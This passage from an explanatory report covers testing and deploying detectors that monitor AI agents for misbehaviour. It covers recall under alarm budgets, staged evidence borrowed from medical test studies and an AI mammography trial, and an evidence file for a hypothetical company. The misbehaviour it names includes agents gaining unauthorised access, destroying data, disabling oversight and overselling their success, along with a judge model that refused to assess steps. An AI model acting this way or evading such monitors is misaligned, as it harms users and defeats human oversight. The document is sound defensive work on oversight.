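On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, every version of the intervention cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% or lower. The success rate of another agent, GLM-4.7, fell by zero to four points. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed so often that the intervention could disrupt few successful runs, and the agent's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

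Vasudev and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how well each agent handles interruptions. The critic was also least accurate on MiniMax (AUROC 0.90, compared with 0.97 and 0.98 for the others), which may have contributed. But inaccuracy can't be the whole problem, because they calculate that even perfect predictions would have improved success by only four to eight points.

They recommend trying an intervention on 50 tasks first. In their ALFWorld pilot, the agent failed 89% of tasks without the critic. The critic rescued about 12% of those failures (r) and disrupted about 56% of the successes (d). At those rates, the formula predicts an improvement when the failure rate is above 82%, and the critic did improve results. The estimate of d is rough because there were so few successes to disrupt. Agents also vary from run to run, so some tasks will change from success to failure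 without any intervention. Running the unassisted agent twice on the same tasks would show how many.

For a misbehaviour detector, p is much lower, but preventing misbehaviour is usually worth far more than completing one task. If the invented company used its d = 3 detector to stop sessions automatically, it would stop 46 misbehaving sessions and about 1,000 innocent ones each week. To justify this, the benefit of stopping a misbehaving session would have to be at least 22 times the harm of stopping an innocent one.

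An alarm may also fail to prevent anything. If nobody is watching a session, no alarm will come. A reviewer may wrongly dismiss the alarm, or read it after the damage is done. The share of misbehaviour that the company stops is therefore

coverage × recall × share confirmed by reviewers × share stopped in time

where each rate applies to the cases that got through the previous step. If all four are 95%, the company stops 81%. To stop 90%, the four rates would have to average more than 97%. A developer can measure the product directly by planting harmless copies of attacks in live traffic and counting how many the company stops.

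### Evidence in stages

A medical test can be accurate without helping patients, so researchers usually try it on stored cases first, then compare outcomes for people who did and didn't get it. A misbehaviour detector can go through similar stages.

The first stage is a held-out test. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt et al., 2015) is a 30-item checklist for reporting comparable studies of medical tests. Its items include how the researchers selected patients, whether they chose the threshold beforehand, and whether the people who judged the true diagnosis knew the test result. Readers also need to know how severe the disease was and what other conditions the people without it had. For a misbehaviour detector, the equivalents are the subtlety of the attacks and the share of hard negatives.

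Under STARD, studies should also report what happened to cases without a clear result. This can matter for detectors too. When Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo, the model refused 174 times to judge a step, and the detector flagged those steps by default. Leaving out these refusals reduced the false alarm rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

The second stage is a shadow run. The invented company could score a million sessions in one week. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would expect 1,000 false alarms, give or take about 60, which would measure the rate far more precisely than most held-out tests can. The run would also reveal delays, computing costs and types of session that nobody had thought to test. It would provide little evidence about recall, because nobody would know which sessions involved misbehaviour. The company should decide beforehand what to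 do if it finds a serious case, because ignoring one for the sake of the experiment would be hard to defend.

In the third stage, reviewers receive alarms from a small part of the traffic, such as 10% of accounts. The company learns how long checks take and how often reviewers recognise planted attacks. Random audits of unflagged sessions provide some evidence about misbehaviour the detector missed. Progress will be slow because 10% of accounts would contain only about ten misbehaving sessions a week.

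In the last stage, the company could compare outcomes by randomly assigning half of its accounts to the new detector and leaving the rest with its existing safeguards. Suppose 20 misbehaving sessions a week cause damage under the existing safeguards, and the detector would prevent 40% of them. The company would then expect ten damaging sessions a week in the half without the detector and six in the half with it. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, it would need about 120 damaging sessions across both halves, or about eight weeks of data.

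A trial that runs the detector on half the accounts has to count incidents the same way in both halves. If it counted incidents that the detector found, the accounts with the detector would seem to have more incidents. If customers or audits uncovered only one incident in ten, the trial would take about a year and a half. No such trial is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the evidence has to come from planted attacks.

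### The mammography trial

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women shows what a comparison of outcomes can establish. Half the women had standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, an AI system scored the scans and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. The trial therefore tested relying on the AI, because the AI replaced a second reader for most women in this group.

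Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. The table combines these results with the number of cancers found at screening, which the trial's researchers had published earlier.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
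| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had no more false alarms, and interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, were the trial's main outcome because they include the ones that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it passed. That is good evidence that hospitals can use the AI to save work without missing many more cancers. Confirming a true 12% reduction would take a trial about 11 times as large.

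Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding extra cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers may have been dangerous ones caught early, while others might never have caused harm. A misbehaviour detector's recall can rise in the same way if it finds many trivial violations, even if the number of damaging incidents hardly changes.

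### An evidence file for a million sessions a week

The table shows what the invented company might require for each decision. The last column shows which entries are value judgements and which are calculated.

| | To switch on | To rely on | Value judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Unauthorised access, destroying data, disabling oversight | The same three, tested separately | Yes |
| Alarm unit | One session | One session | No, it matches how reviewers work |
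| Timing | After the session | Before a risky action runs | No, it follows from the use |
| Budget | 1,000 alarms a week | 1,000 alarms a week | Yes |
| Baseline to beat | Text classifier with the same labels and budget | The same | Partly |
| Lower limit on recall | 20% | 90% stopped in time, for each kind | Yes |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% | Yes |
| Misbehaving test sessions | 100, from different tasks | 103 of each kind, at most 5 not stopped | No |
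| Innocent sessions | 100,000 for calibration, then a one-week shadow run | The same, after every model update | No |
| Hard negatives | At most 20 of 1,000 flagged | The same | The limit of 3% is |

The detector has to target a narrow range of misbehaviour. Zhang found severe overselling of success in about 2% of sessions in a public dataset. If the company's agents oversold at a similar rate, including overselling would add 20,000 cases a week and leave reviewers no time for the dangerous ones, so overselling needs its own detector and budget.

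The 20% minimum for recall depends on the cost of a check and the value of finding a misbehaving session. At $10 each, 1,000 checks cost $10,000 a week. If finding a misbehaving session is worth $1,000, the reviewers have to find ten a week to cover the cost. Ten is 10% of the expected 100, but the company isn't sure of the prevalence and allows for only 50, which raises the minimum to 20%. The $1,000 is a value judgement, and managers should approve it explicitly.

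The limit on hard negatives protects customers whose legitimate work looks suspicious. If at most 20 of 1,000 such sessions raise an alarm, the company can be 95% confident that the true alarm rate for such sessions is below 3%.

Suppose the d = 3 detector, with a threshold set on 100,000 calibration sessions, catches 44 of the 100 misbehaving test sessions. The lower limit on its recall is about 35%, well above 20%. If the text classifier catches only 14 of the same sessions and the shadow run produces fewer than 1,000 alarms, the company should switch the detector on.

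The company should not rely on the detector for access that makes misbehaviour ten times as damaging, because that requires 90% recall and even the cascade reaches only 86%. The test is also hard to pass. If the company stopped 97% of each kind of attack, it would pass a test with 103 attacks about nine times in ten, and all three tests about three times in four. If the detector's scores for misbehaviour and normal behaviour follow two bell curves, 97% recall at a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires an effect size of about 5.

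The company could more easily rely on the detector if it restricted the new access. If only 10,000 sessions a week had that access and reviewers spent all their time on those, the company could tolerate a false alarm rate of nearly 10%. At that threshold, the same d = 3 detector has about 96% recall. It would have a reasonable chance of passing the tests if reviewers recognised nearly every attack and responded before the action ran. The other 990,000 sessions would need other safeguards.

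The file should also say when to withdraw the detector or the access. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a pass this year may not hold for next year's models. Reasonable conditions for the company would be:

- The detector raises more than 1,000 alarms a week for two weeks running. It should then recalibrate the threshold and repeat the recall test.
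- Fewer than five of 25 planted attacks in a week raise an alarm. At 44% recall, this would happen by chance about once in 300 weeks. If recall fell to 20%, it would happen in about two weeks out of five.
- The company updates the agent's model, or more than 10% of tool calls use tools that were not in the training data. Any extra access should stop until the detector passes again.
- A dangerous session gets past a detector that the company relies on. The extra access should stop until staff can explain the miss. For a detector that is only switched on, a single miss is no reason to withdraw it, since the company already expects more than 50 a week.
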